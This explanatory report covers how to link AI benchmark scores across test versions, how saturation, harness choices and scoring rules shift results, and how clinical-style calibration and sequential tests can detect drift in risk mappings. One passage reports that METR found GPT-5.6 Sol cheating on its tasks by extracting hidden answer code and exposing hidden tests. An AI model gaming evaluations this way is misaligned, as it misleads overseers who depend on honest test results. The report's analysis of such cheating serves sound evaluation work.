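Suppose the developer carries over 20 tasks. The zero has moved by 0.8, so each task should look 0.8 easier on the new scale. Seventeen do, but three look 2.3 easier, which means that recent models solve them far more often than their old difficulty predicts. The developer should search for published solutions to those three and drop them from the link. If it averaged all 20, it would get a shift of about 1.0, and every new model would appear 0.2 more able than it is. An anchor can also become harder, for example if it relies on a website that has since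 closed. New models would then look weaker than they are, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

This comparison detects only the tasks whose difficulty has changed differently from the rest. If the answers to all 20 tasks had leaked to the same extent, their difficulties would have changed together and the developer would have mistaken the leak for a rise in ability.

Rerunning an old model can show whether a test has changed, if the developer has kept the model's files and runs it without internet access. The old model can't have learned answers published after its training, so a large change in its score must come from the tools, the marking or the tasks. A model accessed through an online service is less reliable for this, because a company can change its behaviour after release, as SecureBio's biology tests showed. The developer can check for leaked answers by comparing a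 new model's results on published tasks with its results on secret tasks that used to be equally hard.

METR has made a similar comparison for its time horizon, a measure that resembles item response theory but bases each task's difficulty on the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, on which it should succeed half the time. About 15% of the tasks are public, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares results with and without them. Excluding the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5–10% for most models, but reduced it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

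METR suspects that the 40% drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result, though a drop this large could also indicate leakage. Almost all of it came from a group of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of them, in one case going from never succeeding to always succeeding. These tasks involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that elsewhere too. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. A gap between public and private tasks does not prove leakage unless the two groups require the same skills.

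### Epoch's common scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses linking to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It applies the formula above, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task and the average score in place of the probability of success. The researchers had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of other models connects their tests. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an old and easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

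They also checked whether the scale could predict a measure that wasn't used to build it. They fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, did worse than guessing the average.

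Epoch AI now publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index and updates it regularly. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as the basis for the index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to these two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult on this scale.

| Ability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
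|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point rise in ability adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, ARC-AGI. Someone comparing the raw percentages might conclude that models had improved much faster on ARC-AGI.

A cut-off score on the index is awkward to maintain because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so each new result can slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that the two fixed points may also change. A developer that set its cut-off at 155 would have to store the exact data and code behind that number, or a model could cross the cut-off because of somebody else's test results.

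A deeper problem is the assumption that a single number can describe ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall ability. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than expected and Google's Gemini models scored higher. A cut-off converted from a programming test to an image test might therefore be too strict for one company's models and too lenient for another's. A mapping of hacking risk is safer if it links hacking tests only to other hacking tests. Epoch already publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

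The method also needs enough overlap. Anthropic runs its own version of the index on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the organisation, the connection between the internal and public data is too sparse to compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's, although both use the same formula. Because the method uses average scores, a leaked question raises the average, and the check on individual anchor tasks isn't available. Ho and colleagues would have preferred results for each question, but these aren't published for many benchmarks.

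### What saturation does to the error

Linking can't restore information that a test no longer provides. In item response theory, a task adds a² × p × (1 − p) to the precision of an ability estimate, where a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones and p is the model's chance of solving it. This contribution is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when the model is almost certain to solve or fail the task. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is one divided by the square root of the sum of these contributions.

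Suppose a test has 40 tasks, the same number as Cybench, all equally difficult and with a slope of 1.

| Tasks solved | Estimated ability above the tasks' difficulty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (50%) | 0 | 0.32 |
| 36 (90%) | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| 38 (95%) | 2.94 | 0.73 |
| 39 (97.5%) | 3.66 | 1.01 |
| 40 (100%) | no upper limit | not defined |

One more lucky success raises the estimated ability by about 0.1 at a score of 50%, but by about 0.7 at a score of 95%. The second increase is almost as large as the shift between the developer's two versions.

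Error in measuring a model's ability carries over into the risk estimate. Suppose a model is at the developer's cut-off, where the mapping puts attackers' chance of success at 40%. If the model solves half of a 40-task test, the 95% range for its ability corresponds to success rates from 33% to 48%. If the tasks are so easy that the same model solves 95% of them, the range is 25% to 58%, and the lower end is the same as attackers' success rate without AI. These ranges leave out any error in the mapping itself.

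A perfect score on 40 tasks gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. A model with less than about a 93% chance of solving each task would solve all 40 less than 5% of the time, so the model's ability is probably at least 2.55 units above the tasks' difficulty. It could equally well be 3 or 30 units above, so a saturated test can't rule out a dangerous ability. By the same reasoning, a score of zero gives only an upper limit.

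*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% places a model at 161.6 on Epoch's index, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4. The calculation probably exaggerates the loss of precision, because it assumes equal scatter at every score, whereas real scores vary less near the extremes. The more recent *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's September 2026 model does without writing out its reasoning. The model nearly saturated the test, and the estimate of its horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

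Mixing easy and hard tasks postpones saturation but makes estimates less precise across the whole range. If 40 tasks are spread over a wide range of difficulty, only a few will be near any particular model's level. A developer that cares mainly about one cut-off is better off putting many tasks close to it and adding some much harder ones to show how far a model has exceeded it.

### When the procedure moves the score

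Everything so far assumes that developers run and mark the test the same way each time. They often don't, which can change scores by more than the difference between two generations of models.

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. The score reflects how few moves the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model, manages its memory and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

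| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting controls how much computation the model uses for thinking. It changes the score a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. More effort doesn't always raise the Standard score, since low effort did worse than none. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort, so no fixed correction converts scores from one to the other. A developer that changed its harness would have to run its shared models again in the new one.

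GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI released before Astra, shows the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and summaries. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and later its oldest moves as well. OpenAI has a financial interest in its advice because it sells the service it recommends for such tests, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

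People soon compared scores from the two procedures. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

ARC Prize now reports both results, because a common harness is fairer for comparing companies and the adapter comes closer to what a model can do with its provider's tools. The adapter result is more useful for mapping scores to risk. An attacker will use whatever features make the model work best, and a developer that tests without them may wrongly rule out a danger. The developer still needs to run the old harness for a while to distinguish improvements in the model from improvements in the software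 around it.

The rule for scoring attempts can affect the result even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% range 5 to 40). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

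How to mark a model that cheats on a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do a long programming task, so this should probably count as a failure when measuring how much work it can do alone. But finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is itself a form of hacking, so a mapping from scores to hacking risk loses relevant evidence if it records the exploit only as a failure. The developer could count such exploits separately. At a minimum, it has to choose the marking rule before seeing the result, and re-mark the older models if the rule changes.

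Statistical choices can change a score without anyone rerunning a model. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. An extra term in the calculation had made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, so it also changed the apparent rate of progress. Comparing a new model's corrected figure with an old model's uncorrected one would underestimate the improvement.

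The shape of the fitted curve can also lower a model's score when its performance improves. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Fitting the formula to these failures flattens the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. If stronger safeguards were required above 10 hours, the real record would have triggered them and the better one would not. Across the reasonable methods that METR tried, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

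METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its scores, often a factor of two in either direction. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes most of the resulting changes in scores to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to new testing software. METR could separate these causes because it had retested many of the old models.

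Faulty tasks can hide saturation. If four of 40 tasks are impossible because of marking errors, a model that can do everything else scores 90%. The formula converts that score to an ability of 2.20 with a fairly small standard error, but the model has a perfect score on the 36 working tasks, which gives only a lower limit on its ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set. It found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

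On the faulty problems, a model that works out a correct but different solution may fail, while one that remembers the published solution passes. These problems make up at least 16% of the set, so a score well above 84% may partly reflect memorization. Repairing them would help but would create a new version of the test, so the developer would have to regrade old models' answers before comparing them with new ones.

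### The price of a harder test

The obvious remedy for saturation is a harder test. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that Irregular, which tests models for leading developers, released a harder hacking test in June 2026, and that others are working on more. It also quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who says the company's AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, so it has a reason to advertise this, but the weakness of the old tests is not seriously in dispute.

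Much of the cost comes from finding out how difficult the tasks are for people. ARC Prize did this cheaply by testing about 500 members of the public. It paid each $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed, or about $13 per game attempted before bonuses. Testing for dangerous abilities usually requires specialists and much longer tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and for most tasks it uses only the times of those who succeed, so a failed attempt costs money without producing a usable time.

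If 50 new tasks each take a specialist 32 hours, two successful attempts at each would require 3,200 hours of work. At $300 an hour, that is $960,000, excluding the cost of failed attempts and of writing the tasks. Two attempts also give only a rough measure of difficulty. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempt times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task, researchers guess its length, and 80% of their guesses fall within a factor of four.

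Time is the other constraint. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. Ho and colleagues estimated that time horizons double about every five months. At that rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a leading model would reach 32 hours after about seven months, when the expensive new 32-hour tasks would be most informative. Ten months later the horizon would be 128 hours, four times the length of those tasks, and a team that had spent a year writing and timing them would have gotten little use out of them.

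The developer also has to start on the new test before the old one becomes useless. To link the two, it needs models that solve a middling share of the tasks on both. If the new test arrives late, strong models will have near-perfect scores on the old one and weak models will score close to zero on the new one, so neither group will be much help in working out how to convert scores between the tests.

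This arithmetic leads to the forecast that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out a dangerous ability in a leading model. The forecast seems plausible for software and hacking, but it depends on progress continuing at the recent pace, and it applies less well where models still fail for reasons that longer computer tasks don't capture. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1's poor result on Anthropic's DNA-screening test could still set an upper limit on its performance there. Developers already have to rely on judgement for the strongest models, but old tests will remain useful for smaller and cheaper ones, which may still fail them.

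## Testing for drift when outcomes are frequent

The hypothetical developer can now place new models on the same scale as old ones. But a model that scores 1.2 today may help attackers more, or less, than a model with that score did when the experts made their estimates. To find out, the developer must count how often attackers succeed and compare the count with the mapping's prediction. Hospitals have long dealt with this problem and have far more data. Their clinical risk models use a patient's age, test results and history to estimate the probability of an outcome such as kidney injury or death. Hospitals often learn within weeks what happened to thousands of patients. Most of the tests below come from medicine, and some from weather forecasting.

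### Calibration intercept and slope

An analyst who has both predictions and outcomes can fit a line between them in log-odds:

log-odds of the observed outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds

If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. The fitted value of b is the calibration slope. To get the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. A positive intercept means events happen more often than predicted, and a negative one means they happen less often.

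A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on estimating surgical risk, gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome, and near zero for a group in which 25% do. Such a model may still be reliable for patients at medium risk. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too moderate, with the high ones too low and the low ones too high.

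Errors in a mapping's intercept and slope suggest different causes. If free hacking software helps every attacker equally, whatever AI model they use, the intercept rises and the slope stays at 1. If each unit of model ability adds 0.8 to the attackers' log-odds instead of the 0.5 the experts assumed, the slope is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6.

The error in the developer's first mapping was almost entirely in the intercept. In the 600 staged break-ins, the slope was about 1.1 and the intercept about 0.76, so the attackers' odds of success were roughly twice the predicted odds for every model.

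### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Like the developer's first mapping, a clinical model can have a large intercept error and still rank cases correctly. Statisticians call this ranking ability "discrimination" and often measure it with the C-index. The C-index is the share of pairs of people in which the model gives the higher risk to the person who has the event first. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

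In *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated drift. They fitted a survival model to 10,000 simulated patients, tested it on new data over five quarters, and repeated this 600 times for each scenario. In one scenario, the event rate fell from 5% a year in the first quarter to 2% in the last. The average C-index in the last quarter was 0.81 whether or not they had updated the model, and every calibration slope was within 0.02 of 1. But without updates, the model's calibration intercept moved further from zero every quarter.

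Re-estimating the baseline rate each quarter reduced the error but did not remove it. The intercept still reached −0.26 by the end, which means roughly 77 events occurred for every 100 predicted. Each correction used data from the previous quarter, when the rate was higher, so the model was always a little out of date.

Tanner and colleagues also fitted a model of death from covid-19, using the health records of a million people in the UK. They fitted the original version to data from January to April 2020 and tested it on four later periods. The last column below converts their intercepts into approximate numbers of deaths.

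| Test period | C-index | Calibration intercept | Deaths for every 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | 0.95 | −0.82 | 44 |
| August–October 2020 | 0.92 | −2.12 | 12 |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 175 |
| February–April 2021 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 61 |

The model ranked people very well throughout, but its predicted number of deaths was far too high, then too low, then too high again as waves of infection came and went. A correction based on one quiet period can make the next error worse. After the researchers recalibrated the model on data from August to October, deaths over the following winter were about 24 times its prediction. Cybercrime may also come in waves, so one good or bad quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change.

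Models in use at hospitals have shown the same pattern over longer periods. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven statistical and machine-learning methods on admissions to US hospitals for military veterans. One set of models, built on admissions from 2003 and tested on the next nine years, predicted acute kidney injury during a hospital stay. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) covered a second set, built on 2006 admissions, that predicted death within 30 days.

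All the methods continued to rank patients well but became less well calibrated. They increasingly overestimated risk as kidney injuries and deaths became less common. Among the kidney models, the errors of different methods also diverged when the relationship between patients' characteristics and outcomes changed. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than ordinary regressions. Davis concluded that regressions need more frequent checks, which would apply to the developer's mapping because it is a very simple regression.

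*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical systems in use at hospitals, found that calibration usually worsened earlier and more than ranking did. Missing and late data often preceded the decline and were more closely associated with it than changes in the patient population were. The equivalent for a cyber mapping would be a change in how companies record attacks, which the developer should rule out before concluding that attackers have improved.

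Some drift makes no difference to decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that the calibration of sepsis and delirium models had shifted without reducing their clinical usefulness. Likewise, if a developer's limit for attackers' success rate is 40%, a shift from 5% to 7% would hardly matter, but a shift from 38% to 42% would.

### The invented mapping fails a test

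The developer has a new model with an ability of C = 1.2, below the cut-off of 1.39, so it releases the model without stronger safeguards. It then pays people to use the model in 100 attempts at a realistic break-in. The mapping gives log-odds of −1.10 + 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.50, or a success rate of 37.8%, so it predicts 37.8 successes. The exercise produces 52.

If the mapping is right and the attempts are independent, the standard error of the number of successes is

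√(100 × 0.378 × 0.622) = 4.8

The observed number is 14.2 above the prediction, or about 2.9 standard errors. A result at least this high would happen by chance about once in 600 such exercises. The calibration intercept is the observed log-odds (0.08) minus the predicted log-odds (−0.50), or 0.58.

This error affects the decision because the 95% range for the true success rate, about 42% to 62%, is entirely above the developer's 40% limit. The model therefore needed the stronger safeguards, even though the mapping did not call for them.

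The calculation exaggerates the evidence if the attempts are not independent. Suppose 20 teams made five attempts each, and results within a team have a correlation of 0.25. The correlation doubles the variance, so the standard error rises to 6.9 and the deviation is only about 2.1 standard errors. The developer should therefore record who made each attempt, and should prefer using more teams to having each team make more attempts.

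Even a clear failure could have either of two causes, and the developer can't tell them apart because data from only one level of ability can't be used to estimate a slope. Attackers may have become better in general, or each unit of AI ability may help them more than the experts thought. People without the model would now succeed about 37% of the time under the first explanation, but still 25% under the second. Another 100 attempts by people without AI would usually be enough to tell which is right. Before running them, the developer should check that the tools, time limits and defences matched those in its original record.

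### Looking at the results repeatedly

A developer that monitors its mapping will want to look at the results every month, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If it tests a fresh batch each month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Testing the cumulative results every month and stopping as soon as they look significant has a similar effect.

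Ordinary tests of calibration are valid only if the analyst fixes the test period in advance. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) removes this restriction for weather forecasts by using e-values, which are measures of evidence that an analyst can check at any time. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the forecasts are well calibrated, so a large value is evidence of miscalibration.

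One way to construct an e-value is to bet against the mapping at the mapping's own odds. The developer starts with an imaginary dollar. Before the exercise, it chooses the success rate that it wants to be able to detect, say 50%. After each attempt, it multiplies its money as follows:

- after a success, by 0.50 / 0.378 = 1.32
- after a failure, by 0.50 / 0.622 = 0.80

If the mapping is right, successes happen 37.8% of the time and the average multiplier is 0.378 × 1.32 + 0.622 × 0.80 ≈ 1, so the developer can't expect to make money. Its chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often it checks the results, so it can treat reaching $20 as evidence against the mapping at the 5% level.

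Suppose that the 100 attempts came in five batches.

| Attempts so far | Successes in the latest 20 | Total successes | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 11 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 6.4 |
| 80 | 12 | 42 | 32 |
| 100 | 10 | 52 | 60 |

The developer could have stopped after 80 attempts and skipped the other 20, but a test that allows early stopping gives weaker evidence. One divided by the e-value is a cautious p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the mapping is right), and 1/60 is about 0.017, compared with about 0.002 for the single test on 100 attempts. The bet on an alternative of 50% would also lose money if attackers had become less successful. To detect that, the developer needs a second bet on a lower rate, and a stricter limit for the two together. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes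 a method that estimates the alternative from earlier outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it.

A long record of accurate predictions can hide a later change. Suppose the developer had run 100 attempts the year before and 38 had succeeded, almost exactly as predicted. By the end of that year, its dollar would have shrunk to about five cents. The 52 successes in the second year would raise it only to $3.30, well below the limit.

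A cumulative-sum chart, a control chart that factories use to detect production faults, avoids this. The developer uses the same multipliers but adds their logarithms to a running total, so each success adds about 0.28 and each failure subtracts about 0.22. If the total is below zero at the end of a batch, the developer resets it to zero, which prevents good results in the first year from building up a large negative total. If the total is zero when the second year starts, it reaches 3.5 after 80 attempts and 4.1 after 100.

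The developer also has to choose a limit for this chart. With a limit of 3, false alarms would be at least 20 batches apart on average. A limit of 5 would raise that minimum to 148 batches, but the chart would have missed the change in the example. A cumulative-sum chart detects changes that start late, but unlike the e-value test, it will produce a false alarm if it runs long enough.

### Calibration curves and adaptive windows

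Hospitals with a steady stream of patients can track how predicted risk compares with observed risk across its full range. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) uses a dynamic calibration curve, which relates each predicted probability to the current best estimate of the true one. Each new outcome moves the curve slightly, so recent patients count for more than old ones. The gap between the curve and perfect calibration measures the current error.

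Their system then checks whether this error is growing, using an adaptive window, a set of recent results whose size changes with the data. The usual procedure splits the window into an older and a newer part at many possible points. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, the software raises an alarm and drops the older part. While the error stays stable, the window grows and the estimates become more precise. In the simulations, the windows left after an alarm contained mostly data from after the drift began, so they could also be useful for re-fitting.

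A short window follows changes quickly but contains few events, while a long one mixes old conditions with new. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients for a model of survival among people in hospital with covid-19. At 100 staged attempts a year, a developer would need 20 years to fill a window that size. Most AI mappings therefore have too little data for dynamic curves, and a developer with a few hundred attempts should use an e-value or a cumulative-sum chart instead.

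### How many events a test needs

For incidents, the number of expected events matters more than the number of companies or people under observation. Suppose that a mapping predicts E incidents in some period and the true rate has doubled. Chance typically moves a count of independent incidents by about the square root of its expected value. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the count exceeds E + 1.645√E. If the true expected number is 2E, the count will be above 2E − 0.84√(2E) about 80% of the time. To detect the doubling with 80% probability, these two numbers have to be equal, which gives

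√E = 1.645 + 0.84 × √2 = 2.83, so E is about 8

The same calculation for smaller increases gives much larger numbers.

| Increase in the true rate | Expected events needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 29 |
| 20% | 165 |
| 10% | 640 |

The normal approximation is slightly optimistic for small counts. With eight expected events, a strict 5% test requires at least 14 observed events, and a doubled rate produces that many 73% of the time. These figures also assume a single test on a date fixed in advance, so continuous monitoring needs more events.

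Clinical data easily meet these requirements. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) uses data on 108,002 hospital admissions between June 2012 and December 2020, of which 2,756 led to a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. That is about 27 cases a month, enough to detect a doubling of the rate in nine days and a 20% increase in six months. If a mapping predicts two attacks a year, detecting a doubling would take four years, and developers would have replaced the AI models several times by then.

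### Late reports, missing reports and changed behaviour

Reports of outcomes also arrive late. If a company takes six months to discover a break-in, the most recent two quarters will always look safer than they were. The developer can partly correct for this by allowing the same reporting time for every quarter, for example by counting only the attacks that companies reported within six months of the quarter's end.

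Late outcomes also complicate the sequential tests. If the developer predicts attacks over the next twelve months and makes a new prediction every month, it issues eleven more before it can check the first. Because the periods overlap, an analyst can no longer simply multiply the e-values and stop at any time, as *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains. One solution is a stricter limit, which *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* gives as 2.718 × ln(k) / 0.05 for a 5% test, where k is the number of steps between a prediction and its outcome. For k = 12, the limit on the combined e-value rises from 20 to about 135. Staged exercises avoid the problem because the developer sees the result of one attempt before the next begins.

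Changes in reporting can be worse than delays because a larger sample does not correct for them. If there are 1,000 attacks a year and a new law raises the share that victims report from 30% to 45%, reports rise from 300 to 450. That is 8.7 standard errors above the expected number, even though attackers have done nothing different. A change in reporting can also hide a real increase. If attacks double while the share reported halves, the count stays the same. A developer could look for such changes by tracking a kind of crime that AI should not affect, since a new reporting rule would probably raise both counts. Regular surveys that ask a fixed sample of companies about attacks, including those they did not report, would be better.

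Predictions can also change the outcomes later used to test them. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which models that predicted death or kidney injury could impair their own later performance and that of other models. If a model predicts a high risk of death and doctors then prevent it, the record shows a patient who looked dangerously ill and survived. Refitting the model to such records without accounting for the doctors' intervention would make the warning signs look less serious than they are.

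Safeguards that a developer adds after a high estimate can distort a test of its mapping in the same way. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related medical example. If a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130, a risk model that uses the new reading and also subtracts the drug's full benefit counts part of that benefit twice. A developer can make this mistake by lowering its risk estimate because it has added safeguards, then lowering it again because observed attacks have fallen. The developer should compare observed attacks with a prediction that already includes the safeguards.

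### Tests that use no outcomes

When outcomes are late or missing, analysts often monitor the inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes changes in the cases a model receives from changes in the relationship between a case's characteristics and its outcome. In the first kind of change, a model built on elderly patients might start receiving younger ones, while the same symptoms still indicate the same illness. Comparing old and new inputs can detect this without any diagnoses. But if the same symptoms start to indicate a different illness and the patients look the same, the comparison won't detect the change.

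The inputs to an AI mapping include the scores of new models and the kinds of request that users make. If the share of requests about hacking doubles, the developer should investigate, but the increase doesn't show whether attackers succeed more often. If companies stop installing security updates, attackers will succeed more often without any change in the scores or the requests. Monitoring a model's answers has the same limit. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when given the same radiology exam questions several months later. A difference like this is a good reason to rerun a benchmark, but it doesn't show whether real-world risk has gone up or down.

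### Which AI outcomes are frequent enough

Staged attacks are probably the best source of outcomes for the tests in this section, because the developer can choose how many to run and knows the result of each. Some real-world outcomes are also frequent, but each has a drawback.

| Outcome | Enough events? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in staged break-ins | Yes, if someone pays for a hundred or more | Volunteers and test networks may differ from real ones |
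| Clicks on simulated phishing emails | Yes | They test only one step of an attack |
| Accounts that a developer closes for misuse | Usually | The number depends on how well the developer detects misuse |
| Reported fraud and ransomware | Yes | Reporting changes, and few reports show whether AI helped |
| Destructive attacks on power or water systems | No | Several years may pass before a test can detect a change |

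Frequent events can test only part of a mapping. Thousands of phishing results might show that AI has doubled the rate at which employees click on malicious links, but not how often intruders go on to steal anything. The developer should therefore test each frequent step against the prediction its experts made for that step. For harms so rare that nobody expects to observe one, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, the developer can test only the steps that would have to come first.

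## Checking a biological mapping against laboratory trials

Analysts can't stage an epidemic the way a developer can pay for 100 staged break-ins, and they learn very little by waiting for a real one. Suppose one panel puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.997¹⁰, or 0.97, if the lower figure is right, and 0.985¹⁰, or 0.86, if the higher one is. That outcome is therefore only 1.13 times as likely under the lower figure, and an analyst who began undecided between the two should end up 53% confident in the lower one. It would take nearly 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

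An actual epidemic would be stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely in any one year under the higher figure. But even under that figure, the chance of seeing one within a decade is only 14%. Ten years without an epidemic would, on their own, rule out only annual risks above about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

That leaves the steps before an epidemic: how well a model answers biology questions, how much a novice can work out on a computer with the model's help, and whether that novice then succeeds in a laboratory. Only one large randomised trial has tested the laboratory step.

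### Putting a number on the risk

Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR, used a laboratory result as the main input to his mapping. His GovAI paper, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combines historical cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable events. He supposes that AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that a separate study of the operational side of an attack also gives significant results. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. He equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Specialists and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

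The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey that based its questions on AI test scores as well as laboratory skills. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful general forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts expected models to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio, which developed the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists by April 2025.

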